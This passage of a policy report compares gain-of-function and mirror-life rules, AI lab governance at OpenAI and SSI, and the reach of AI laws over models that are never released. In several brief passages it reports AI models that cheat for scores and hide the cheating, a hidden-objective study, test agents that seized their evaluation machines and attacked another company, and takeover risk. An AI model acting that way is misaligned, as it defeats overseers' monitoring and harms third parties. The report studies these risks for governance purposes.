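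Three cases in about five years may mean that hardly anyone proposed such work, or that agencies were not referring it. Outsiders could not tell which, partly because the committee was secret. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know notes that not even GAO received the committee members' names. The chair said that NIH staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, so there was a real reason for secrecy. Still, it is hard to see how the public could have trusted a committee with unknown members and almost no visible cases.

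### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House published a replacement that would have put many more experiments through special review. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), much of the pressure for it came from the COVID-19 pandemic and American funding of bat-virus research in Wuhan, though the new rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in the New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He marked it down because the government would still tell the public little about the risky projects it approved.

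Universities spent a year preparing for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. It allowed 120 days to write one, which put the deadline in early September 2025.

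The new policy bears the date 20 July 2026. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), no federal money may go to research with a biological agent that meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which species it infects, or recreating an extinct pathogen. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Work that only might fit this description counts as *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after a review:

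1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could fit the definition.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risk.
3. A single national board, independent of the funding agencies' own reviewers, examines the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The agency decides, and the institution's committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is keeping to the plan.

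The national board has a different job from the old committee. The plan has to change the experiments so that they involve no dangerous gain-of-function work, and the policy specifically rules out a plan for doing such work safely. The board must also publish its members' names and an annual report, which answers part of the complaint about secrecy. Fifty years after Cambridge, the government encourages institutions to put local residents on their own committees but doesn't require it.

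The penalties are severe for a rule about grants. An institution that breaks the policy can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their projects fall outside the definition. Grant agreements must also make compliance "material" to payment, which makes it easier for the government to sue over false statements as fraud.

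Scientists disagree about how much the policy forbids. Lipsitch told Science that it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Under a footnote, for instance, the benefits of work towards vaccines and treatments should count against the risks, but the policy does not specify how much. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes the review of borderline cases because no list could anticipate everything biologists will try.

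Earlier rules relied more on lists of pathogens. A researcher could check a list in a minute, but the lists missed anything new. A rule about outcomes can cover a new organism, but somebody has to predict what an experiment will do. Lawmakers face the same choice for AI when they decide between a compute threshold and a description of dangerous abilities.

The suspension has already affected research that seems unlikely to cause a pandemic. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign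 collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead.

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to send their guidance to research institutions, which had until mid-January 2027 to set up committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and review board are in place. Purely computational research is still allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a novel pathogen with software, but the prohibition applies once a proposal includes plans to make it.

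### Mirror bacteria

The July 2026 policy also forbids federal funding for the creation of *mirror organisms*, which nobody has yet made. A footnote adds their creation to the list of dangerous outcomes.

Many biological molecules are *chiral*, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so both might fail to stop it.

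In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making such an organism and published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. Several of them had regarded mirror life as a long-term goal but changed their minds while studying the risk, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* in The Straits Times. They estimated that the ability to make it was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published in November by the research organisation RAND, gives a range of ten to 30 years.

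The danger is still a prediction. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness. British government advisers have also pointed out that reversed molecules might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, as the news site KZ24 reported in *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. But nobody can test whether a mirror bacterium would be dangerous without creating one, so the 38 scientists put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it. If the scientists are wrong, the world misses out on an interesting organism with no obvious buyers, but if they are right and someone builds it anyway, the loss could be permanent.

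RAND's strategy for preventing mirror life, which Homeland Security News Wire summarised in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, rejects the usual approach of adjusting rules as evidence comes in. There would be few reliable warning signs before the first organism was created, and by then it might be impossible to contain. The strategy also advises against secrecy, because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and recommends that the United States start by working with China. Some proposals for a treaty against superintelligence use similar reasoning.

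It is hard to decide where research leading toward mirror bacteria should stop. Mirror molecules are useful on their own. The body breaks them down slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer, and the December 2024 paper supported continuing that research. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would let chemists make long mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also be one of the most difficult components of a mirror bacterium. Each part may be harmless and valuable by itself and still bring the whole organism closer, so being able to build and test the parts safely does not settle whether anyone should build them.

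There is as yet "no established mechanism" for deciding which of this research to restrict, according to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*. The warning has had some effect. Scientists and regulators met in Singapore in September 2026 to discuss limits, and the American footnote removes one large source of funding. But 虎嗅网 reported that month that no government had yet banned the work by law, so a laboratory with a private donor or a foreign funder could lawfully attempt it.

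### Thin evidence on accidents and lost research

Infections from laboratories have killed people. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in the building. In 2004 two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS, and the resulting outbreak infected nine people and killed one. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

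These cases establish that escapes happen, but they do not say much about how often. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, tried to estimate the danger of work on transmissible, virulent flu in 2014. They took past infections in high-containment American laboratories, about 2 for every 1,000 laboratory-years, and multiplied by the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic, which they put between 5 and 60 per cent:

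0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 pandemics per laboratory-year

0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012 pandemics per laboratory-year

This estimate amounts to one pandemic in about 800 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Fouchier replied that his laboratory had vaccinated staff, sealed cabinets and other protections that the average did not reflect. He estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, so the result depends almost entirely on the choice of assumptions.

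The consultancy Gryphon Scientific assessed the risks for the government during the 2014 pause and found that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would happen. Part of the problem is that institutions report accidents but nobody counts all the experiments that went well. Reporting duties also depend on funding. NIH's August 2026 draft would require the institutions it supports to report every incident in their laboratories at the two highest containment levels, and any infections or dangerous releases in their other laboratories. That should improve the figures for those institutions but not for private laboratories.

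The benefits lost to restriction are nearly as hard to measure. In *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO found that this research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but it found no broad agreement on how far the work had led directly to practical results. Counting suspended projects gives only a minimum for what a rule stops, because it leaves out experiments that scientists never propose because they expect a refusal.

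The evidence on security rules is somewhat better. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and three colleagues studied how American research on anthrax and Ebola changed after Congress tightened control of dangerous pathogens. More scientists were publishing more papers than before, largely because the government had greatly increased spending. But each paper cost two to five times as much research money. New buildings or harder problems, rather than the rules, may explain some of that increase.

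### Work that no public funder pays for

American policy on risky biology generally leaves out privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* finds no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties, apart from a programme for certain listed agents and toxins. U.S. Right to Know cites an example from GAO's work in which a privately funded laboratory told the CDC that it planned to combine the original SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19. The government would not have known about the plan if the laboratory had not disclosed it.

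Even whether an experiment is publicly funded can be unclear. In 2022 researchers at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. NIH asked why it had not heard about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to ask NIH first, because NIH grants had helped pay for tools and facilities but not for this experiment. It did have permission from Boston's public health commission, which regulates such laboratories regardless of who funds them, much as Cambridge has done since 1977.

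The July 2026 policy narrows the gap. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous work funded by others and report it each year. But an institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to have equivalent checks, and the main sanction is that it may have trouble getting federal money later, which a company with no interest in grants can ignore. The 2025 order had set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funds and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers. More than a year later, the policy left the question to a working group and acknowledged that stopping all such research would take a new law.

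The listed agents are an exception because the law regulates possession. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required anybody holding a *select agent*, one of several dozen pathogens and toxins on an official list, to register with the government. Inspectors visit the laboratory, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Some experiments need separate approval. Unregistered possession is a crime for universities, companies and hobbyists alike. When the rules came out in late 2002, Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an official estimate that they would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year.

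Registration applies only to organisms that regulators have already listed. CDC added hybrids of the two SARS viruses in November 2021, after the private laboratory had volunteered its plans. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, HHS officials told GAO that adding a newly emerged pathogen during an emergency would burden hospitals and testing laboratories with inspections and paperwork. Regulators may therefore be most reluctant to list a virus when research on it is most urgent.

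Funding conditions would miss most of the important AI developers, since private investors and company revenue pay for nearly all frontier models. Requiring anyone who holds something dangerous to register is a more promising approach, because it also covers a laboratory with no customers and no grants. Regulators could require registration for large clusters of chips, or for the weights of models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests. This would be less useful against the first model of a new and dangerous kind because, as with a mirror bacterium, nobody can list it by name before it exists.

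## Private laboratories without a product

Conditions on public grants do not apply to most AI developers, but some founders have tried to set limits on themselves. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2024, one of its founders started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

### OpenAI outgrows its donors

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, believed that researchers who did not have to earn a return could put the public first. The charity had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its purpose. Usually only the directors of such a charity and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Anyone else who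 thought OpenAI was reckless probably could not take it to court.

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donations came to only about $130 million, and training large models was becoming far more expensive. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The charity's board kept control of it, and employees moved to the subsidiary and received equity. To protect the charitable aim, OpenAI capped what investors could earn. In the example from Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and the charity got any profit beyond that. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023, and supplied the data centres OpenAI used.

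In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he had his job back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company could not operate without its staff or Microsoft's computers.

The Harvard chapter calls such employees and suppliers "superstakeholders", people or companies that have a large stake in future profits but are not ordinary shareholders. Founders who worry about the profit motive usually protect the board from shareholders. OpenAI did so, but it also gave equity to the people it most needed to keep, who would lose money if the board slowed the company down. Money was probably not the only reason for the revolt, since the board had refused to give the company's leaders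 specific examples of Altman's lack of candour.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, sells its models but has tried another way to protect its board. A trust with a duty to act for humanity's long-term benefit has the right to elect three of the five directors. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue the trustees. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable product.

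### What OpenAI's charity kept in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its subsidiary into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The charity would hold shares but give up control. Investors led by the Japanese company SoftBank could cut a financing round of up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

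In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, more than thirty people, including legal experts, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They also challenged OpenAI to explain why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all. Sceptics quoted in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* thought OpenAI had changed course only because of public and legal pressure, and that the charity's control would mean little without enforceable duties and independent oversight.

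The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI accepted conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company. Wiblin (2025) says in *OpenAI*, a podcast episode about the deal, that the charity's mission legally overrides profit in decisions about safety and security, and that its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an unsafe model. The foundation also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its control depends on these special rights, because 26 per cent of the shares would not be enough to win a vote.

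Removing the profit caps also changed how much the charity stands to gain. Suppose the caps for all investors had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion in profit, the charity would have received little or nothing under the caps, whereas a 26 per cent stake would bring it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but its stake would bring only $2.6 trillion. The foundation can receive additional shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would narrow the difference. The public loses the most from the removal of the caps if one company's AI ends up doing much of the world's work.

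It is uncertain how well anyone can enforce the new duties. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that no court has held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for failing its public mission, and argues that the plan moved enforcement from public agencies to the company's own shareholders. The final deal did so only in part. The attorneys general still supervise the foundation as a charity and can hold OpenAI to the conditions it accepted, and Delaware must receive notice before significant changes in governance. But the attorneys general do not examine each model before its release, and a lawsuit would probably come too late to prevent it.

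The committee is closer to those decisions. One of its members is Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI and then at the US government's main AI agency. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces lectures in which Christiano said, speaking only for himself, that developers should probably slow down now. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast as they could. The foundation has therefore given a seat to someone who takes the danger seriously, but the events of 2023 are still a reason to doubt that a committee could hold out for long against the company's staff and investors.

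### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. When the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced its investment in SSI, it described the company as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI says its approach is to "scale in peace", according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. The idea is that researchers with no product to launch don't have to hurry to match a rival's.

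SSI raised $1 billion within four months and $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion and with no revenue. NVIDIA did not disclose the size of its July 2026 investment, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts it at $5 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) put SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion, while Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives $8 billion. The higher figure is consistent with adding the reported $5 billion to the more than $3 billion that SSI had already raised, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Most of the new money will presumably go on computing, since the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that SSI had only a little over 50 employees.

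SSI is a private, profit-seeking company that has ruled out early products. Sutskever and Levy lead it, and Gross has left for Meta. It has no publicly known equivalent of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust, so nobody outside the company and its investors appears to have the power to stop it. Some AI laws also impose their strictest duties only on companies with revenue above a threshold, so a company without sales is exempt from those duties.

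SSI's public safety commitment is very short. Singh reports that the company's website says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. SSI has not said publicly how it would measure this, who would judge it, or what it would do if safety fell behind. In August 2026 机器之心 wrote that SSI had published no research in two years. Bostrom's worry about close races might justify keeping SSI's methods secret, but he wanted developers to be open about safety techniques and governance, and SSI has been open about neither. NVIDIA says it received "rare access" to the research before investing, so at least one investor has examined work that has not been made public.

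SSI may not wait for superintelligence before it releases something. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he might change the plan, either because superintelligence took too long or because people needed to see powerful AI at work. He compared AI with aircraft, which became safer largely because engineers studied crashes. Globes reported in August 2026 that some investors were also pressing for a product, and that one expected a first model by the end of the month. SSI has shown no sign of a release since.

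Many other companies have a similar plan. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35 per cent had a commercial product. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, raised $2 billion and already sells a service for customising models. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, by contrast, is a non-profit that works on safety mechanisms whose guarantees researchers can analyse before deployment. Most of the laboratories without a product are at an early stage, and their funders expect them to have one eventually.

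### Gans's model of a socially minded developer

Even an organisation that kept its promises might not make the world safer, because others could build what it refused to build. The economist Joshua Gans examined this in a 2023 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* He assumed nearly everything OpenAI's founders had hoped for: that AGI is possible, that a safe version is cheap to make, and that some funders will accept less profit to get it.

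Gans's *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* describes a model with two kinds of developer. A socially minded developer sells only safe AGI and wants as little unrestricted AGI in use as possible, but it has to recover its development costs. A profit-seeking firm can sell either version or both. Some users will pay extra for the unrestricted version, and others don't care which they get.

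Say there are 100 users. Sixty would pay $10 for either version, and forty would pay $10 for the safe version or $30 for the unrestricted one. Serving an extra user costs nothing.

| Who is selling | Socially minded developer earns | Profit-seeking firm earns | Users of unrestricted AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socially minded developer alone, at $10 | $1,000 | – | 0 |
| Firm alone, safe version at $10 and unrestricted at $30 | – | $1,800 | 40 |
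| Both, with the safe version at $10 | $600 | $1,200 | 40 |
| Both, with the safe version free | $0 | $800 | 40 or more |

The firm has more to gain from being first. It can spend up to $1,800 to win the race, while its rival can spend only $1,000, so Gans predicts that the firm will win. He also finds that a firm with no competitors will choose to sell a safe version, because that lets it charge more to people who want the unrestricted one.

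Suppose the socially minded developer gets there first anyway. If building AGI costs $900, the developer can recover that from its own sales and keep the firm out by threatening to give the safe version away, which would limit the firm's revenue to $800. But if building AGI costs $500, the firm will enter whatever the developer does. Charging $10 for the safe version changes nothing, since forty people still use the unrestricted one. Giving it away forces the firm to cut its price from $30 to $20. If there were also people who would pay $25 for unrestricted AGI but had no use for the safe version, they would now buy it too. A developer that expects this has no reason to try hard to be first.

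The socially minded developer could still win over all forty users by paying people $20 each to take the safe version. Because it cannot tell which users need persuading, it would have to pay everyone, for a total of $2,000, twice the most it could earn. In the working paper, Gans wrote that the developer had "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise the use of unrestricted AGI. The published version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025), concludes instead that it could do so only "at a prohibitive financial cost".

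The result depends heavily on some users paying extra for unrestricted AGI. If nobody in the example would pay more than $10 for either version, both developers could earn $1,000 and the firm would lose its advantage. An enforced ban on selling unrestricted AGI would have a similar effect. Gans concludes that lasting safety points to a global project run by governments, but his model supports regulation of private firms about equally well. The result also requires funders who insist on recovering their costs. A donor willing to lose any amount could win the race or pay for the subsidy, though few people could afford either.

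Gans's model also measures harm by how many people use an unrestricted product. That suits a chatbot that helps criminals better than a superintelligence that escapes from its builders before anyone has bought it. The danger from a superintelligence depends on who builds it and how carefully. A cautious developer that built one first might do a great deal of good, or might cause the disaster itself.

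OpenAI and Anthropic have social missions and are among the leading developers, but they got there by selling products and taking investors' money. Gans would expect roughly that of an organisation that wanted to stay in the race, so their success may not be evidence against him. *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) derives the prices that a socially minded AI firm should charge to improve welfare and limit the disruption to jobs. A firm can follow that advice only if it can afford to give up some profit, and Gans doubts that it can.

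### Customers and competitors

The case for commerce is that customers want to control what they buy. An assistant that ignores instructions loses sales, so the company has a financial reason to fix it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) offers some support for this. It categorises 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39 per cent, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training. Researchers first developed this kind of training as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful. Another 24 per cent were about interpreting what happens inside a model, where the benefit to customers is less direct.

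However, customers can only reward what they notice. In the lectures that Wiblin introduces, Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better. A customer may be as happy with a well-disguised false result as with an honest one. Customers also want systems that obey them, which does not protect other people if the customer is a criminal.

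*To regulate or not* (2019) gives a simple formal version of the argument that competition makes developers hurry. A safe developer gives up some payoff in each round of work and needs *W* rounds to finish. An unsafe one keeps that payoff and works *s* times as fast, so it needs only *W/s* rounds, but it may lose all its gains in a disaster. If *W* is 100 and *s* is 1.25, the unsafe developer finishes after 80 rounds.

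When two equally good developers compete for a single prize, each has an even chance of winning if both are careful. If only one is careless, it wins unless it has a disaster, so carelessness improves its chance of winning as long as the chance of disaster is below one half. In the model, only the careless developer suffers from its disaster. Real developers might have even less reason to be careful, because much of the harm from losing control of an AI system would fall on other people.

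The companies themselves provide some evidence of this pressure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November 2026, says that pausing the training of its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also complains of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It has an interest in rules that bind its rivals, so its account calls for some caution. The pause also shows that a company under heavy competition can stop for a while. But a company that wants its competitors to face the same rules probably feels the pressure it describes.

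Customers seem to push companies towards everyday reliability, while competition limits how long companies will spend on dangers that customers cannot see. A laboratory without products faces less competition, but it also loses the complaints, outside tests and accidents that would reveal its mistakes. SSI still faces some competition, because others are also trying to build superintelligence and its investors will want to know who is ahead.

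Delaney and colleagues also looked for safety research that companies were neglecting and would probably go on neglecting. They judged each type of research by whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it obey regulations or make its products more useful. Three types did badly:

- *Model organisms of misalignment* are AI systems that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, so that they can study the behaviour and test remedies. The companies had published one paper on them.
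- *Multi-agent safety* is about the risks when AI systems interact. There were no papers.
- *Safety by design* means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with a mathematical proof of how they will behave. There were two papers.

The figures leave out unpublished work, and the three researchers deliberately ignored the possibility that a company's staff might care about safety for its own sake. Their forecast already looks too pessimistic about model organisms. In March 2025, Anthropic described training a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenging four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. Companies have also had a stronger reason to study multi-agent safety since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

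Safety by design has changed less visibly. It often means giving up some ability in return for a safety guarantee, and the resulting system is hard to sell while competitors offer the ability without the guarantee. A laboratory with patient funders and no customers would be well suited to this work, which the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence is attempting. SSI has far more money and says it has a new route to "robustly aligned" AI, but other researchers cannot check or use that work until SSI publishes it.

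## What AI laws in force require of development that is never sold

SSI escapes some AI rules because lawmakers tied them to revenue. Lawmakers have used four *triggers*, or conditions that bring a developer under a law: putting a product on the market, earning a certain revenue, training with a certain amount of computation, and offering a service to the public. A laboratory that trains a very capable model but never lets outsiders use it meets only the computation trigger.

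Three of the five laws compared here already apply. China's measures on generative AI services have applied since August 2023, and the European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois phases its law in during 2027 and 2028.

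### Five laws and their triggers

The AI Act resembles European rules for toys or medical devices, most of which apply once a product goes on sale. The European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the European market, even free of charge. It also covers anyone who puts a system into service, including "for own use in the Union". A model is the trained network, and a system is the working application around it. A laboratory without customers can therefore be covered when it puts a system into service for its own use, but for models the article mentions only placing them on the market.

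Article 2 also contains two research exemptions. One covers systems and models that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The European Union's (2024) definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market", a period that never ends if the developer never places the model on the market.

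The Act's strictest rules for models concern *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These rules do not apply to models that fall outside the Act.

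AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, companies it controls, and companies that share an owner with it. A laboratory inside Google would therefore count as large even if it sold nothing, but a minority investor's revenue does not count toward the threshold.

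New York's law originally combined the computation threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has California's computation and revenue thresholds.

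The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, does the same. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act goes further than the other two by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year.

All three states also define a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set. An open-ended search that evolves agents inside a simulation could use far more than 10^26 FLOP without any such data. It is unclear whether the resulting agents would count as foundation models, although they would be among the hardest kinds of AI for developers to control.

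China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to organisations that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and a filing that describes their algorithms. The measures do not cover an organisation that develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public, however capable its models are.

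Chinese rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, apply even to work with no customers. Companies, universities and institutes must set up a review committee if their AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions. Outside experts must also review some projects on highly autonomous decision systems.

### A laboratory that never releases its model

Suppose a laboratory with no revenue or affiliates trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^26 FLOP, three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one. Only its staff ever have access to the model, and they use it for their own research. To make the comparison fair, suppose also that the laboratory does some of this work in each of the five places and that the New York and Illinois laws are fully in effect.

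| Law | Duties with no revenue | What $600 million in revenue adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably none for the model; possibly some for the internal system | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | A published safety framework; summaries of internal-use risks every three months; an anonymous reporting channel; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
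| New York RAISE Act | Report incidents within 72 hours; make no misleading statements | A framework and summaries, as in California; a disclosure statement; a share of the regulator's costs; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Report incidents within 72 hours; make no misleading statements; protect whistleblowers | The same additions as in New York, plus an anonymous reporting channel and a yearly independent audit |
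| China's generative AI measures | None | Nothing |

The three states also require every frontier developer to publish a report about a new model, but only when the developer gives outsiders access to the model. The laboratory never gives outsiders access, so it does not have to publish a report.

The remaining duties are weaker than they look. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute limits that term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind of incident, and the most relevant to hard-to-control AI, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The laboratory would have to report this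 even if nobody got hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

California could not fine the laboratory under SB 53 for failing to report, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. New York's law has the same limit, and so does the version of the Illinois bill that the state Senate passed. California's whistleblower protection has more force, because an employee who works on these risks can sue any frontier developer for retaliation, ask a court to stop it and recover legal fees. The safety staff of a laboratory with no revenue may therefore be better placed than the state to enforce the law.

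The European entry is uncertain because the AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, calls the Act's coverage of internal use an open question. He favours a reading in which building and testing a system is exempt until people inside the company start using it. The Act would then apply, unless the company made the system solely for scientific research and development.

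The example laboratory might qualify for that exemption if designing better AI counts as scientific research and its staff use the model for nothing else. If they also used it to screen job applicants, research would no longer be the model's sole purpose. Without the exemption, the burden on its research might still be small, because the Act's heavier duties for systems apply to listed uses such as hiring, and AI research is not listed. According to the explanatory text at the front of the Act, the duties for models should also not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

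Pistillo notes that the provider of a model that the Act does cover must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development. If two laboratories trained identical models, therefore, only the one planning to release its model would have to manage those risks under European law.

### What the revenue changes

Suppose the laboratory also earned $600 million last year by selling scientific instruments. The model and the way staff use it are the same. The laboratory's legal position doesn't change in Europe or China, but in the three American states it becomes a large frontier developer.

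A large AI laboratory must now write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the laboratory decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk that a model will evade human oversight. These duties suit a model that is never released, but a company counts as large only if it has substantial revenue. Money from investors is not revenue, so SSI would not count as large however much it spent on training.

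New York and Illinois add something close to a registration system. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing a statement that gives its owners, offices and contacts. This is less than a licence, since neither law lists grounds on which officials may refuse a statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.06 per cent of the laboratory's revenue. The more useful part may be the regulator's public list of filers. A laboratory with no revenue would not be on it, so the state might never learn that its model existed.

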